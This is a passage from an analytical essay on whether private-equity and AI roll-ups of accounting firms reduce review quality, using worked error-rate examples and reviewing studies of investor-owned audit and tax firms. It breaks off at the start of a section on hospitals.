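Licensing rules mostly let a firm decide how long its reviewers spend on each file, so the decision depends on what the owner gains from shorter reviews and what the resulting errors cost it. One theory is that review gets worse because investors profit from shorter reviews immediately but pay for the errors later, if ever. The opposing theory is that investors bring tools and standards that small practices cannot afford, and that they have a valuable reputation to lose. Worked examples with invented figures show when each theory would be right.

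### What the owner gains

Buyers often price a firm as a multiple of its yearly profit. At a multiple of twelve, each dollar cut from yearly review costs adds twelve dollars to the firm's value. Suppose a group prepares 10,000 tax returns a year and spends an hour reviewing each one, at a cost of $100. If it cuts each review to fifteen minutes, it saves $750,000 a year, and its owner can sell it for $9 million more.

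Weaker review can raise profit well before the owner bears the cost of the extra errors, and the owner may never bear it. A client who paid too much tax may never find out, and one who paid too little may hear from the tax authority after two years, when the fund may already have sold the group. A buyer can see the higher profit in the accounts, but not the extra errors.

Partners who own their firm also keep each dollar they save on review, but they usually can't turn that dollar into twelve by selling the firm, and many expect to still work there when a client complains. Private equity owners can give reviewers shares so that they also gain from a higher sale price. When Prosperity Partners, an accounting group, passed from one private equity owner to another, its staff shared $18 million of the rise in value, according to Malik's *Blueprint for a ‘Cinderella story’* (2026). Shares give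 a partner a reason to protect the firm's name, but they also reward her for less thorough review. If she held 2% of the invented group, she would gain $180,000 from the shorter reviews.

General Catalyst, which invests in AI roll-ups, says in *The Future of Services* (2025) that the companies it backs aim to double their profit margins, often to 30% or 40%. Marc Bhargava, who runs its roll-up programme, put the usual margin in service businesses at 5% to 10% in an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *The Revolution in Services*. He expects prices to stay about the same, so the cost of earning each dollar would have to fall from 90 or 95 cents to 60 or 70, a cut of 22% to 37%. Tax AI, the system at Current's accounting firms, saves about a third of preparation time, but preparation is only part of a firm's costs. The rest of the cut has to come from other costs, and review is one of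 the larger ones left.

Bhargava says he sees this "less as a cost cutting game" than as a way for the same staff to serve more clients. Either approach can leave a reviewer with less time per file. If her caseload doubles and her hours don't, she has half as long to review each file, unless the software has also taken over drafting she used to do herself.

Investors can make some of their gain without changing the work. *The Vertical AI Playbook* (Harrison and Segal, 2025) quotes Brad Jacobs, who built several large companies through acquisitions, on the value of buying businesses at lower multiples than the buyer's own shares trade at. If the invented group pays $6 million for a practice with $1 million of profit, the practice is worth $12 million inside the group on the first day. Current says it intends never to sell its firms, and if it does keep them, it will still own them when complaints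 arrive.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models a firm that deploys AI and sets its checking budget to minimise the cost of checking plus the share of damage from unchecked work that it has to pay for. As that share approaches zero, the budget falls to the lowest feasible level. In a licensed profession, that level is whatever the supervision rules enforce, which for a tax return may be little more than a signature. A more hopeful result for roll-ups is that a firm that deploys more AI has more at stake and so should spend more on checking, provided that it bears a real share of the losses.

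### How many errors get through

The residual error rate, the share of finished work that still contains an error, follows from two numbers. Let e be the share of drafts that contain an error and d the share of those errors that review catches. The residual error rate r is then

r = e(1 − d)

Suppose human preparers make an error in 8% of the 10,000 returns, and reviewers catch 75% of the faulty drafts. Suppose also that only 3% of AI drafts have errors.

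| Invented case | Faulty drafts | Share caught | Faulty returns filed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drafts, full review | 800 | 75% | 200 |
| AI drafts, full review | 300 | 75% | 75 |
| AI drafts, heavier caseload | 300 | 30% | 210 |

Better drafts cut the number of faulty returns by more than half if review stays the same, but when reviewers carry a heavier caseload, clients end up slightly worse off than before, even though the drafts are much better. The AI drafts leave fewer faulty returns than the human drafts did as long as reviewers catch more than a third of the errors, because the break-even catch rate d solves 0.03 × (1 − d) = 0.02, which gives d = 1/3.

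That is a low bar, and it falls as the software improves. The residual rate cannot exceed the draft error rate, so if fewer than 2% of AI drafts contained an error, these clients would see a lower error rate than before even without review. Reducing review therefore does not always harm clients.

But software with an advertised accuracy of 97% may produce drafts with an error rate far above 3%. Thrive Holdings and OpenAI measure Tax AI's accuracy by the fields it fills in correctly. If a return had 50 fields and the software got each one right 97% of the time, independently of the others, 78% of the drafts would contain at least one error. The formula also counts a $50 mistake the same as a $50,000 mistake, so a firm could reduce r and still do its clients more harm.

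To estimate how much review time a firm can cut before it reaches the break-even rate, Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, borrows an assumption from search theory that each further minute has the same chance of finding an error that is still there. If an hour catches 75% of errors, half an hour catches 50%, twenty minutes 37% and fifteen minutes 29%. Half-hour reviews of the AI drafts would leave 150 faulty returns, twenty-minute reviews 189 and fifteen-minute reviews 212. On these numbers, a reviewer could take on three times as many files before the clients lost out.

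Roll-ups are aiming for caseloads close to that limit. Nathan Labenz, who interviewed Bhargava, described the short-term goal as letting each person handle two to three times more work. Outside the licensed professions, PYMNTS reports that the British rental group Dwelly says one property manager now oversees more than 300 homes, up from about 100. Whether a threefold caseload is safe depends on the true values of e and d, which the companies have not published.

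Whether cutting review time is worthwhile also depends on what an error costs. In the invented example, cutting reviews from an hour to fifteen minutes saves $750,000 and lets through about 135 more faulty returns, or one for every $5,600 saved. Lijo calls this figure the break-even defect cost, though he measures it in minutes. If the average error does less than $5,600 of damage, the cut saves more than the extra errors cost. But an owner who pays for only a fifth of the damage profits until the average error costs about $28,000. Between those two figures, the clients lose more than the owner gains.

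In 1981, the accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo defined audit quality as the joint probability that an auditor will discover a misstatement and report it, a definition that board member George Botic quoted in the PCAOB's *Audit Quality in a Changing World* (2025). AI mainly affects discovery, and an owner's pressure mainly affects reporting. Suppose an auditor discovers 80% of misstatements and insists on correcting 90% of those, which is 72% of all misstatements. If new software raises discovery to 95% but the partner, afraid of losing the client, now insists only half the time, that share falls to about 48%.

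### Why better drafts may get weaker checks

In the table, reviewers who keep their hour are assumed to catch 75% of the errors in AI drafts, as they did with human ones. They may catch a smaller share, even if they work just as hard, because the AI may mostly remove errors that people are good at catching. Suppose the human drafts had easy errors, such as swapped digits, in 6% of returns and hard ones, such as a wrongly classified repair, in 2%. Reviewers caught 90% of the easy errors and 30% of the hard ones, or 75% overall. If the AI cuts easy errors to 1% of returns but leaves hard ones at 2%, the same reviewers catch only half of the total and let through 150 faulty returns instead of 75.

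Rarity also makes checking harder. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports experiments in which people missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare. In one experiment where a tenth of the items were targets, individuals missed more than half of them, and pooling more people's judgments raised the miss rate because the majority was usually wrong about the targets. The participants were labelling data and were not accountants, whose catch rates have been measured separately. But the result suggests that d could fall as e falls, even if caseload stays the same.

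A reviewer may also reasonably decide to check less. In Lijo's model, the worker weighs each minute of checking against the chance of finding an error. In his example, finding an existing error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and missing it takes up 600 minutes later. Checking is then worthwhile only until the chance of a remaining error has dropped to about 0.85%. If the reviewer of the invented returns follows this rule, she spends about 11 minutes on each human draft and 6 on each AI draft, and leaves about 85 faulty returns either way. The better drafts save her time, but clients get more accurate returns only once the drafts are good enough for her to skip the check.

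If the firm pays only a quarter of the cost of a missed error, the stopping point rises to about 3.6%. The firm then spends four minutes reviewing each human draft and doesn't review the AI drafts. Lijo's flat error rate depends on his assumption about search, and does not hold where a reviewer can check everything. Tax AI's citations may let a reviewer check every figure copied from a document, but not whether the client forgot to send a document.

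All of this assumes that the reviewer knows how often the drafts are wrong. Lijo tested what happens when the reviewer, in this case an AI model, doesn't know. The model reviewed short briefs of company figures, 30% of which contained an error. When he gave it the true rate, no wrong figure got through. When he told it the rate was 3%, it checked nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. It corrected the error every time it looked up a line that exposed it, so wrong figures went out only when it hadn't looked up such a line. People may behave differently, but the experiment shows why it matters that firms quote accuracy by field rather than by return, since an accountant who hears "97%" may conclude that few returns need her attention.

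Careful review also limits how fast people can work. In GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks, experts needed 404 minutes to do a task themselves and 109 to review an AI's attempt. Lijo points out that a worker who reviews every draft this thoroughly can work at most about 3.7 times faster, however good the AI becomes. The accountant at Current whose preparation time fell from 180 hours to 15 worked twelve times faster. A tax return with linked sources may be much quicker to check than GDPval's tasks, and the 15 hours may not include all her reviewing. If these don't explain the difference, she must have checked less thoroughly than GDPval's experts did.

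### A second AI checker

A firm could make up for lost review time by having another AI system check the finished returns. If it catches half of the 210 faulty returns in the last row of the table, 105 remain, roughly half the number left when humans wrote the drafts. Catching half seems plausible. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes an AI checker for scientific papers that found 60% of the mistakes planted in them, and 83% of its warnings about real papers were correct.

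But the calculation assumes that the second system catches the drafting system's errors that the reviewer missed. If both systems misread the same handwritten form in the same way, the second will approve the mistake, and if all 210 errors are like this, all 210 will remain. The firm may even be worse off, because a reviewer who sees two systems produce the same answer will probably look less closely.

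*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) gives some idea of how often real systems miss the same errors. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI models from the first half of 2026 and two commercial tools look for them. The best system found 71 and all of them together found 93, so a different second checker can help a great deal. Running the same model again found nothing new. Given their catch rates, the eleven listed systems would together have found practically every error if their misses had been unrelated. Instead, they all missed the same seven, and in each case Litvak had deleted information from the paper rather than changed it.

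In accounting, a missing bank form is one of the hardest errors to see. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that AI systems that check clinical notes also have trouble detecting omissions, and that none of the five kinds of remedy tested made them usable for this purpose. In a separate study it cites, physicians also missed many omissions, but about as many as other errors. Human reviewers may therefore add the most by checking for omissions.

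Researchers disagree about whether buying the checker from another company solves the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between models from the same developer, which is a reason to use a different supplier. But it also found that errors overlap more between accurate models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), AI judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same provider. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared errors even between two kinds of AI judge, and only small gains from combining them. A firm would be unwise to count on the full halving until it has planted errors in its own files and measured the gain.

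Ordinary human review of cases the AI has not flagged gives some protection against errors it misses. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates this for the American food assistance programme, where states and territories have to keep payment errors below a target. When the AI flagged every error of the types it could detect but missed all other types, 21 jurisdictions met the target if staff reviewed only flagged cases, and 27 did if staff also reviewed unflagged cases.

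### One fault in many firms

Before a roll-up buys them, practices make their mistakes separately. Suppose fifty practices each file 200 returns a year and get four wrong. The total will usually be close to 200 faulty returns a year. Now suppose all fifty use one system, and each year there is a one-in-ten chance that an update puts the same mistake into 2,000 returns. The long-run average is still 200 a year, but most years have none. In a bad year, every practice has 40 faulty returns, and clients, the tax authority and the group's insurers have to deal with all of them at once.

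Some of the usual checks also stop working. Comparing a return with last year's won't reveal a mistake the software made in both years. Asking a colleague in a sister firm may not help either, because she will have seen the same treatment on her own files and may assume it is correct.

However, a shared fault gives reviewers many chances to find it. If each reviewer has even a 1% chance of spotting the mistake on a given return, somebody among the 2,000 almost certainly will. Engineers can then, in principle, trace the other returns with the same fault, which nobody could do with 200 unrelated slips. The shared faults that last are therefore mostly ones that hardly any reviewer would recognise, such as a misreading of a new tax rule that the accountants share.

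This protection depends on the accountants having time to make corrections. Srinivasan and colleagues explain that Tax AI improves through the differences between its drafts and the filed returns. If it missed a field and busy accountants also left it blank, the blank would count as correct. Weaker review would then raise r both by letting current errors through and by slowing the improvement of next year's drafts.

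### The case for better quality

The opposing theory is that many small practices already have too little time for review, since a short-staffed owner near retirement does not have an hour for every return either. Botic is worried about private equity, but in his PCAOB speech, speaking for himself, he acknowledged that its capital can pay for succession, recruitment and AI, and that this can improve audits. He also quoted a 2003 speech in which Arthur Wyatt, a leading figure in the profession, said that auditors in the years before Enron collapsed took on more risk to protect their revenue and scaled back long-standing procedures. The auditors' firms belonged to their partners, so partner ownership does not guarantee careful review.

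Software can also check far more entries than people can. Suppose a client's books contain 10,000 entries, of which 20 are false. An auditor who examines a random sample of 60 has about an 11% chance of drawing at least one false entry. Software that reads every entry and recognises half of the false ones would flag about ten. It might also flag 1% of the genuine entries, giving the team about 100 false alarms to check, which is manageable. It will miss a false entry backed by a convincing forged invoice, as an auditor probably would too. For ordinary errors, the gain could be very large, and no cut in review time an owner is likely to make would cancel it.

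A central office can improve the weakest practices in its group. If one practice catches 40% of its errors and another catches 80%, the owner can compare their corrections and bring the better one's methods to the weaker one. Independent practices cannot see each other's files. The worst practice in the group also gets the same software as the best.

The owner's multiple magnifies losses as well as gains. If bad returns drive away clients who bring in $750,000 of profit a year, the invented group loses all of the $9 million it gained by shortening review. A large group with one name and one system also has more to lose from a scandal than a two-partner office, and is a more attractive target for lawsuits. Investors in this field talk as if they know this. Noah Pepper, who runs Multiplier, a company that has bought eight firms, told CFOtech Asia that an AI's answer is "worth zero until a professional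 puts their name on it". International Accounting Bulletin reports that cash flow at one of Multiplier's tax firms rose about 2.5 times in eight months while clients received better service, but it gives no measure of errors.

The argument from reputation is the weakest part of this case, because clients can punish only the mistakes they discover. They will notice a late return or an unanswered call, so a profit-seeking owner has reason to fix those first. The argument from better tools is much stronger, because it does not depend on the owner's motives. It holds as long as drafts improve faster than review gets worse.

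### What each theory predicts

Shorter reviews would fit both the incentive theory and the quality theory, since a firm with better drafts should check them less. To tell the theories apart, researchers need to measure the errors that remain after review. Independent accountants could redo a random sample of returns filed before and after a takeover. If the incentive theory is right, the error rate in filed returns should stay flat or rise even as drafts improve. If the quality theory is right, it should fall, especially in the practices that were weakest before the takeover.

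A roll-up could measure the catch rate by planting known errors in drafts, as Litvak did with papers, and counting how many its reviewers found. It could estimate the share of faulty drafts just as easily by checking a random sample in full. By the standard statistical rule that Lijo applies, if about 150 drafts contained no errors, the group could be 95% confident that fewer than 2% of all its drafts are faulty. A group that files thousands of returns would need one person for a few weeks to check that many.

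The type and timing of errors would also help distinguish the theories. If the incentive theory is right, owners should protect the quality of work where errors surface quickly, such as reporting wages that the tax authority will match against its records, and let it slip where errors surface late, such as a landlord's deductions or an auditor's judgment of bad debts. Review hours should fall most in the year or two before a sale, and less under owners who stay. If the quality theory is right, errors that surface late should decline too, and an approaching sale should make no difference.

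The incentive theory predicts fewer hours per file in firms that investors have bought, even those that have not automated. The workload theory applies whoever owns the firm, so partnerships that adopt AI and raise caseloads should have lower catch rates. Researchers could test the first prediction alone by studying ordinary private equity deals in accounting, which began several years before the AI roll-ups.

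## Studies of investor-owned accounting firms

Private equity funds began buying into large American accounting firms in 2021, so researchers have a few years of deals to check for the shorter reviews that the incentive theory predicts. They have learned a lot about how these firms grow and what they charge, but very little about whether the firms make more mistakes. Most of the deals came before the AI roll-ups, so the evidence is about ownership, not AI.

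### What changes after a deal

The largest study, *Financializing the Professions* (2025), is by Inna Abramova of London Business School and John Barrios of the Yale School of Management. They linked more than 3,600 private equity transactions from 1999 to 2024 to data on mergers, local labour markets and audit fees, which let them follow accounting firms from before a deal to several years after it.

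Barrios reports in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication, that employment at a firm grows by roughly 40% within two years of a deal. Some of that growth probably comes from acquisitions. The chance that a firm completes one within three years rises by 30 to 50 percentage points, and many are in other states. Acquisitions add clients as well as staff, so the employment figure doesn't show that each audit or tax return gets more staff time.

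The share of revenue from tax, consulting and other non-audit work rises by more than 10 percentage points. Suppose a firm earns $30 million from audits and $70 million from everything else. If its revenue grows by 40%, in line with its staff, and the non-audit share rises to 80%, it will earn $28 million from audits and $112 million from the rest. The audit practice is about the same size but has fallen from 30% to 20% of revenue, which could weaken the audit partners in budget disputes. It could also protect them, if the owner looks to consulting for growth and leaves the audits alone. Matthew Bosher, a partner at the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, said in The Wall Street Journal's *Private Equity Has Closer Ties to Companies Auditors Than Ever Before* (2024) that he did not think the audit practice was a key reason for investors' interest.

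Local job markets also become more concentrated, with fewer employers accounting for most of the jobs. Within five years, the affected metropolitan areas are 8 to 12 percentage points more likely to rank in the top tenth for employer concentration in tax and financial analysis jobs. That would roughly double an average area's 10 percent chance. This matters for review because a manager can more easily refuse a caseload she thinks is unsafe if she could find another job nearby.

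Most of the activity in Abramova and Barrios's data involves large mid-tier firms registered with the PCAOB, which inspects audits of listed companies. In other counts, only about a tenth of deals involve firms that do audits. The most likely explanation is that a fund first invests in a fairly large firm, which then buys many small practices, and that the other counts include more of those later purchases. If so, Abramova and Barrios's results describe the larger firms better than the small practices they buy.

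### Fees for benefit-plan audits

Audit fees are hard to compare because a client that grows or takes on a complicated subsidiary needs more work. Abramova and Barrios therefore studied audits of employee benefit plans, such as company pension plans. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA) generally requires plans with 100 or more participants to have an annual audit, and the rules leave auditors little discretion over what the audit covers. The researchers also compared fees for the same plan and the same auditor before and after a deal, so the results can't come from a change in the mix of clients.

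Fees rose by about 7% to 12% within the first year. Within three to four years, they were 20% to 30% higher than in a closely matched comparison group.

The method starts from difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a treated group with the change in a similar untreated group. Suppose an audit cost $20,000 before a fund invested in the auditor and $26,000 three years later, a rise of 30%. If fees at firms without investors rose by 5% over the same period, the estimated effect of the deal is 25 percentage points. The estimate is right only if fees at both groups of firms would have risen at the same rate without the deal.

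The assumption that fees at acquired firms and other firms would have grown at the same rate without the deal often fails. If fees were already rising by 3% a year at the acquired firms and 1% elsewhere, the gap after three years would be about 6 percentage points even if the deal had no effect. A synthetic difference-in-differences design addresses this by giving more weight to untreated firms whose fees followed a similar path before the deal, and to the earlier years that best predict later ones. The weighted group is used to estimate what would have happened without the investor. The weights can't correct for other changes that happen at the same time as the deal. If partners sell their firm in the same year that they decide to raise prices, the method attributes the increase to the investor.

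### What higher fees can and cannot show

Barrios thinks market power is the best explanation for the increases. The rules for these audits change little and the clients are stable, so he doubts that the auditors are doing more or better work. The later increases fit this explanation fairly well, but the first-year increase fits it less well because consolidating a local market takes years. A new owner may instead have noticed that the partners were charging old clients too little, and a client would rather pay 10% more than look for another auditor.

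Higher fees could also reflect better work, since not every auditor follows the standard rules. The US Department of Labor reviewed a sample of employee benefit plan audits in 2015 and found major deficiencies in 39% of them. The rate was about three quarters among auditors with only one or two such clients, and about one in eight among those with the most. A small practice that joins a large group might therefore start doing these audits properly and charge for the extra hours, but it might also do the same work for more money, so higher fees are not evidence of better or worse audits.

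Higher fees can raise an owner's profits without cuts to review. If a firm has costs of $90 for every $100 of revenue and raises its prices by 25% without losing clients, its profit margin goes from 10% to 28%. That is close to the 30% General Catalyst wants from its companies, and the firm gets there without cutting review hours. The fee results cover only one kind of audit, so this calculation shows what is possible, not what firms have done. An owner who can raise prices this much is under less pressure to cut costs, but also has less to fear from dissatisfied clients.

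Abramova and Barrios conclude that efficiency gains from integration appear alongside reduced competition in the deals, as quoted in Preqin's *How private equity investment is transforming the global accountancy industry* (2026). Barrios also writes that outside capital does not necessarily reduce quality.

### A study designed to measure audit quality

*Does Private Equity Investment in Accounting Firms Affect Perceived and Actual Audit Quality?* (Borysoff, Conaway and Riedl, 2024) proposed a direct test of this question. It was written as a registered report for The Accounting Review, which means the journal judges the design before anyone knows the results. This makes it harder for authors to drop an awkward finding. No results appear to be out yet, so for now the study is useful mainly for its design and for showing how few audits were available to study.

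The treated group consists of listed companies whose auditor took private equity money, and the control group consists of other listed companies. Seven accounting firms had announced deals by March 2024. The table shows how many listed clients each firm had when its deal was announced, and how many client-years (one client observed for one year) the researchers expected to have for their tests of audit quality.

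| Accounting firm | Deal announced | Listed clients | Client-years before | Client-years after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grant Thornton | March 2024 | 223 | 399 | 139 |
| Baker Tilly | February 2024 | 66 | 64 | 22 |
| EisnerAmper | August 2021 | 32 | 29 | 139 |
| Cherry Bekaert | June 2022 | 15 | 33 | 57 |
| Citrin Cooperman | April 2022 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Smith + Howard | November 2022 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
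| Schellman | September 2021 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 338 | 528 | 361 |

For actual audit quality, the researchers planned to estimate

quality = β₀ + β₁ × treated + β₂ × (treated × after) + β₃ × after + controls + error

Here "treated" is 1 for a client of an investor-backed auditor and 0 otherwise, and "after" is 1 for the years following the deal. The coefficient β₁ measures lasting differences between the two groups, and β₃ measures changes that affect both groups, such as a recession. The coefficient β₂ measures the extra change among treated clients, which is the estimated effect of the investment.

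The main measure of quality is abnormal accruals. Accruals are the part of a company's profit not yet received as cash, such as sales that customers haven't paid for. Researchers predict a normal level from factors such as the company's growth and equipment, and treat the rest as a sign that its managers may be stretching the figures and its auditor allowing it. The second measure is whether a company's profit just meets or beats zero or the previous year's profit. When an unusually large number of companies do this, some have probably adjusted their estimates to get there.

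The researchers planned to measure perceived quality by comparing how clients' share prices moved on the day of the announcement with how they moved on ordinary days and with the share prices of companies that had other auditors. They also planned to check whether clients changed auditors or rewrote the risk warnings in their annual reports. Audit hours, which the PCAOB would have to supply, are the proposed measure most closely related to the incentive theory.

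A few firms supply most of the study's data on treated clients, which limits what it can find. Grant Thornton and Baker Tilly have 289 of the 338 clients, so the share-price test depends mostly on two announcements about five weeks apart. If news on one of those days hurt medium-sized companies, it would hurt most of Grant Thornton's clients at once. In the test of actual quality, Grant Thornton and EisnerAmper supply 278 of the 361 client-years after a deal. EisnerAmper has 29 client-years before its deal and 139 after, so many of the companies it audited later have no earlier years to compare with.

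Borysoff and colleagues acknowledge the small sample and propose several checks. They would reweight the control group to resemble the treated clients, and repeat the tests without clients of the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC). They also suggest examining about 120 clients of RSM, which sold its entire wealth management business to a private equity firm in 2022. RSM's partners kept no stake in that business, so the sale should not have affected RSM's audits. If accruals at RSM's clients also changed, the cause would probably be something other than investor ownership.

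### What each measure misses

Abnormal accruals describe the client's accounts and only indirectly the auditor's work. A company that gives customers longer to pay during a bad year will have high accruals for an honest reason. An invented bank balance needn't produce abnormal accruals, because the fraud is in the cash. Meeting an earnings target has the same weakness as a measure, since some companies genuinely earn slightly more than last year.

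Borysoff and colleagues note that share prices could rise because investors expect the same audit for less money. A change in audit quality would also have only a tiny effect on share prices. If a deal raised the chance of a serious misstatement by one percentage point, and such a misstatement cost a company 10% of its value, its shares should fall by 0.1%. Shares in smaller companies often move by 2% on a day with no news.

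Restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published, are better evidence because the error definitely existed. But they are rare and slow to appear, and Borysoff and colleagues expected to leave them out because too little time had passed since the deals. Suppose 2% of companies have a serious restatement each year and investor ownership raises that to 3%. A study would need about 3,800 audits in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and Borysoff and colleagues had 361 after the deals. Like Tax AI's accuracy figures, restatements also miss errors that nobody finds.

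PCAOB inspectors examine the audit itself. Their best-known result is the share of inspected audits with a "Part I.A" deficiency, meaning that the auditor signed the opinion without enough evidence to support it. Thomson Reuters' *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* put the 2025 rate at 33% for Grant Thornton, 34% for BDO and 8% for the Big Four together. BDO had chosen an employee share plan instead of a private equity owner, so its similar rate gives no sign that private equity ownership made Grant Thornton worse. The gap between these two firms and the Big Four may only reflect the difference between very large firms and the next tier.

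One year's rates can't show the effect of a deal, however. New Mountain Capital invested in Grant Thornton in May 2024, so any influence it had on the inspected audits was recent. The samples are also small. If inspectors examined 30 audits and found deficiencies in 10, the firm's true rate could be from about 17% to 53%. In its report on Grant Thornton, the PCAOB (2026) said it chose most audits for their higher risk, so the rate is a poor measure of the firm's ordinary work.

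Inspection deficiency rates may not be comparable over time either. The Big Four's combined rate was 26% in 2023 and 20% in 2024 before it fell to 8%. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) called the firms' results "astonishing". If inspectors became more lenient, a firm's rate could fall after a deal even though its audits stayed the same. Any study of inspections therefore needs a control group.

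An audit can also be deficient when the accounts are right. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* notes that only one of the 312 audits reviewed in 2025 led to a restatement. The Center represents audit firms and has an interest in playing down deficiencies, but it is correct to distinguish them from errors in the accounts. An auditor who skips a test usually misses no serious error, because most accounts are broadly right. The deficiency rate therefore measures how well review would work if something were wrong, which is arguably what a study of oversight should measure.

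No published study appears to compare restatements, inspection findings or peer reviews before and after private equity deals, though more research is coming. The programme for the PCAOB's *2025 Conference on Auditing and Capital Markets* (2025) includes a primer on private equity for researchers, a study of its relationship with the attest industry, and a study of audit quality and the ownership of non-audit businesses in China. At another conference that autumn, the PCAOB (2025) featured nine of the 103 research proposals submitted, including one on private equity in accounting firms that is only a design so far.

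### Firms the measures do not reach

All the standard measures except peer review work only for firms with listed clients, because only listed companies have a share price and audits that the PCAOB inspects. Bloomberg Government's *Private Equity-Fueled Shakeup Coming for Accounting Industry* reports that the United States has about 40,000 public accounting firms, most of them small and serving local businesses, and that about two dozen compete for smaller listed companies and fast-growing private ones. Smith + Howard and Schellman, which were large enough to attract private equity early, had no listed clients in Borysoff and colleagues' count, and the typical firm bought in a roll-up is smaller than either.

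Peer review covers audits of private companies, so it could reach more of these firms. Usually, another accounting firm examines a sample of the firm's work every three years and rates it pass, pass with deficiencies or fail. But the firm under review chooses and pays its reviewer. Most firms pass, and the rating would not show a change from a good pass to a poor one.

Tax returns have no equivalent, although the Internal Revenue Service could create one. Paid preparers put an identification number on every return they sign, and the agency audits a small random sample of returns for research. It could link the two to compare errors before and after an investor bought the preparer's firm. The sample might contain only a few returns from any one firm, so the agency would have to pool many acquisitions. Nobody seems to have done this yet.

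### Which firms sell, and how long anyone can watch them

Accounting firms that have taken private equity money so far tended to be high performers, according to Accounting Today's *PE in accounting*. If their audits were better than average to begin with, they could get worse after a deal and still look good beside other firms. Difference-in-differences removes this problem if the gap between the two groups would have stayed the same without the deals. It may not have, because partners often sell when colleagues are retiring and new technology is expensive, and a firm in that position might have declined without an investor. A study would then attribute the decline to the investor even if the investor had slowed it.

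Results from the first seven deals may instead be too favourable to private equity as a whole. Investors prefer firms with capable managers, which might have improved anyway. Later deals will probably involve weaker firms with less say over the terms.

Studies with short follow-up periods tend to miss harm, because misstatements that auditors overlook surface late, sometimes after the firm has changed owners. New Mountain Capital bought into Citrin Cooperman in 2022 and sold to Blackstone in 2025. CFO Brew's *Accounting enters its private equity flip era* (2026) reported that New Mountain paid about 11 times yearly earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation, and Blackstone about 15 times. If Citrin's error rate rises in 2027, researchers will have trouble telling whether New Mountain cut too much, Blackstone did, or the firm was growing too fast.

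IFAC now counts 46 firms worldwide that audit listed companies or other public-interest entities and have a direct private equity investor. A study that began today could examine far more investor-owned firms than Borysoff and colleagues did. But it would also face a new difficulty, because many of those firms and their competitors have begun using AI at about the same time.

### Regulators' fears and clients' hopes

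With so little data on errors, regulators have mostly argued from incentives. George Botic, then the PCAOB's acting chair, said in October 2025 that private equity could lead auditors to put profit above quality. He said this could eventually mean smaller audit teams, less use of specialists and excuses for taking on risky clients. He also admitted that the field has no agreed definition of audit quality, and asked academics whether it should mean a sound process or a correct outcome. If a firm shortens its reviews but its clients' accounts happen to be accurate, its quality has fallen only under the first definition.

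The terms of the deals give regulators some reason for concern. Joe Tarasco, a consultant to accounting firms, told Bloomberg Government that investor-backed firms must meet targets in their contracts to earn periodic payments from their investors (*Private Equity Deals Leave State Accounting Boards on Sidelines*). A partner about to miss a target has a strong reason to sign a file sooner. In 2024 the PCAOB adopted rules that would have made larger firms publish figures on their audit partners' workload and involvement, but it withdrew them in early 2025. Those figures would have helped researchers measure the pressure on partners to sign early.

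The PCAOB's new leadership asked the public in 2026 what its priorities should be. Botic, still a board member, wanted comments on audit quality under private equity and on possible disclosure requirements, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Requests Public Comment on Strategic Priorities in First Open Meeting* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026) reported that respondents named AI and private equity as top priorities in dozens of letters.

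Companies that buy audits are much more optimistic. Source Global Research's *Private equity of audit firms* (2025) surveyed 270 senior audit buyers in June 2025 and found that only 7% thought private equity ownership was bad for the profession. The buyers' main reason for welcoming it was investment in technology. Their second was a belief that investors would have a stronger incentive to deliver high-quality audits, which is nearly the opposite of Botic's view.

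The two sides partly mean different things by quality. Source concluded that buyers care less about compliance with the rules than about better use of data and earlier detection of fraud. Software may well deliver both, but an auditor could provide them while skipping a test that an inspector would expect. The buyers all work for companies with at least 5,000 employees, which rarely hire the kind of firm a roll-up buys, and they choose the auditor rather than rely on the audit as a lender does. The share of buyers who said that private equity ownership would make them more likely to consider a firm fell from 93% in 2024 to 78% a year later.

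Some evidence supports the case for technology and training. In *Do Accounting Firms Benefit from Human Capital Investments?*, Blann, Kleppe and Moon (2023) used difference-in-differences to study Deloitte's opening of a large training centre. Audit quality improved for Deloitte's clients compared with clients of other firms. Deloitte is a partnership and didn't need a private equity owner to pay for the centre, but a firm with 60 staff could not build one. The result supports outside investment only if investors spend the money on improving audits rather than on buying more firms.

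In Accounting Today's 2025 survey, more than two thirds of partners at investor-backed firms said they were satisfied with their firm's experience of private equity, but only 15% of other employees did. Partners usually receive cash from the sale and other employees often don't, which probably explains much of the gap. Just under half of respondents said their firm's culture had suffered, just under a third said the deal had been good for the firm and its culture, and about a fifth had seen no major change.

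Some of the complaints in the survey concern the time available for careful work, though the survey didn't measure errors. One manager said there was "very little room for error" on utilization, the share of working hours that staff bill to clients. Under a strict utilization target, an hour spent rechecking a file counts against a reviewer if the firm can't bill for it. But a partner at another firm said that utilization had always mattered there, and that people now blamed private equity for it.

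## Studies of investor-owned hospitals, nursing homes and medical practices

Accounting researchers struggle to measure errors because nobody records the ones that reviewers miss. Medicine has better records. When a patient in an American hospital falls or catches an infection, the hospital is supposed to note it on its bill to Medicare, the public insurance programme for people aged 65 and over. Medicare's files also show when each patient died. Investors also entered medicine earlier than accounting. *Private Equity in Orthopaedics* (2026) dates their first purchases of American nursing homes and hospitals to the early 2000s, and their turn to specialised physician practices to about 2015.

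These studies cover ownership and staffing, and they can show whether a new owner with strong reasons to raise profits makes licensed work less safe. They don't test AI, which clinical trials examine separately.

### Hospitals

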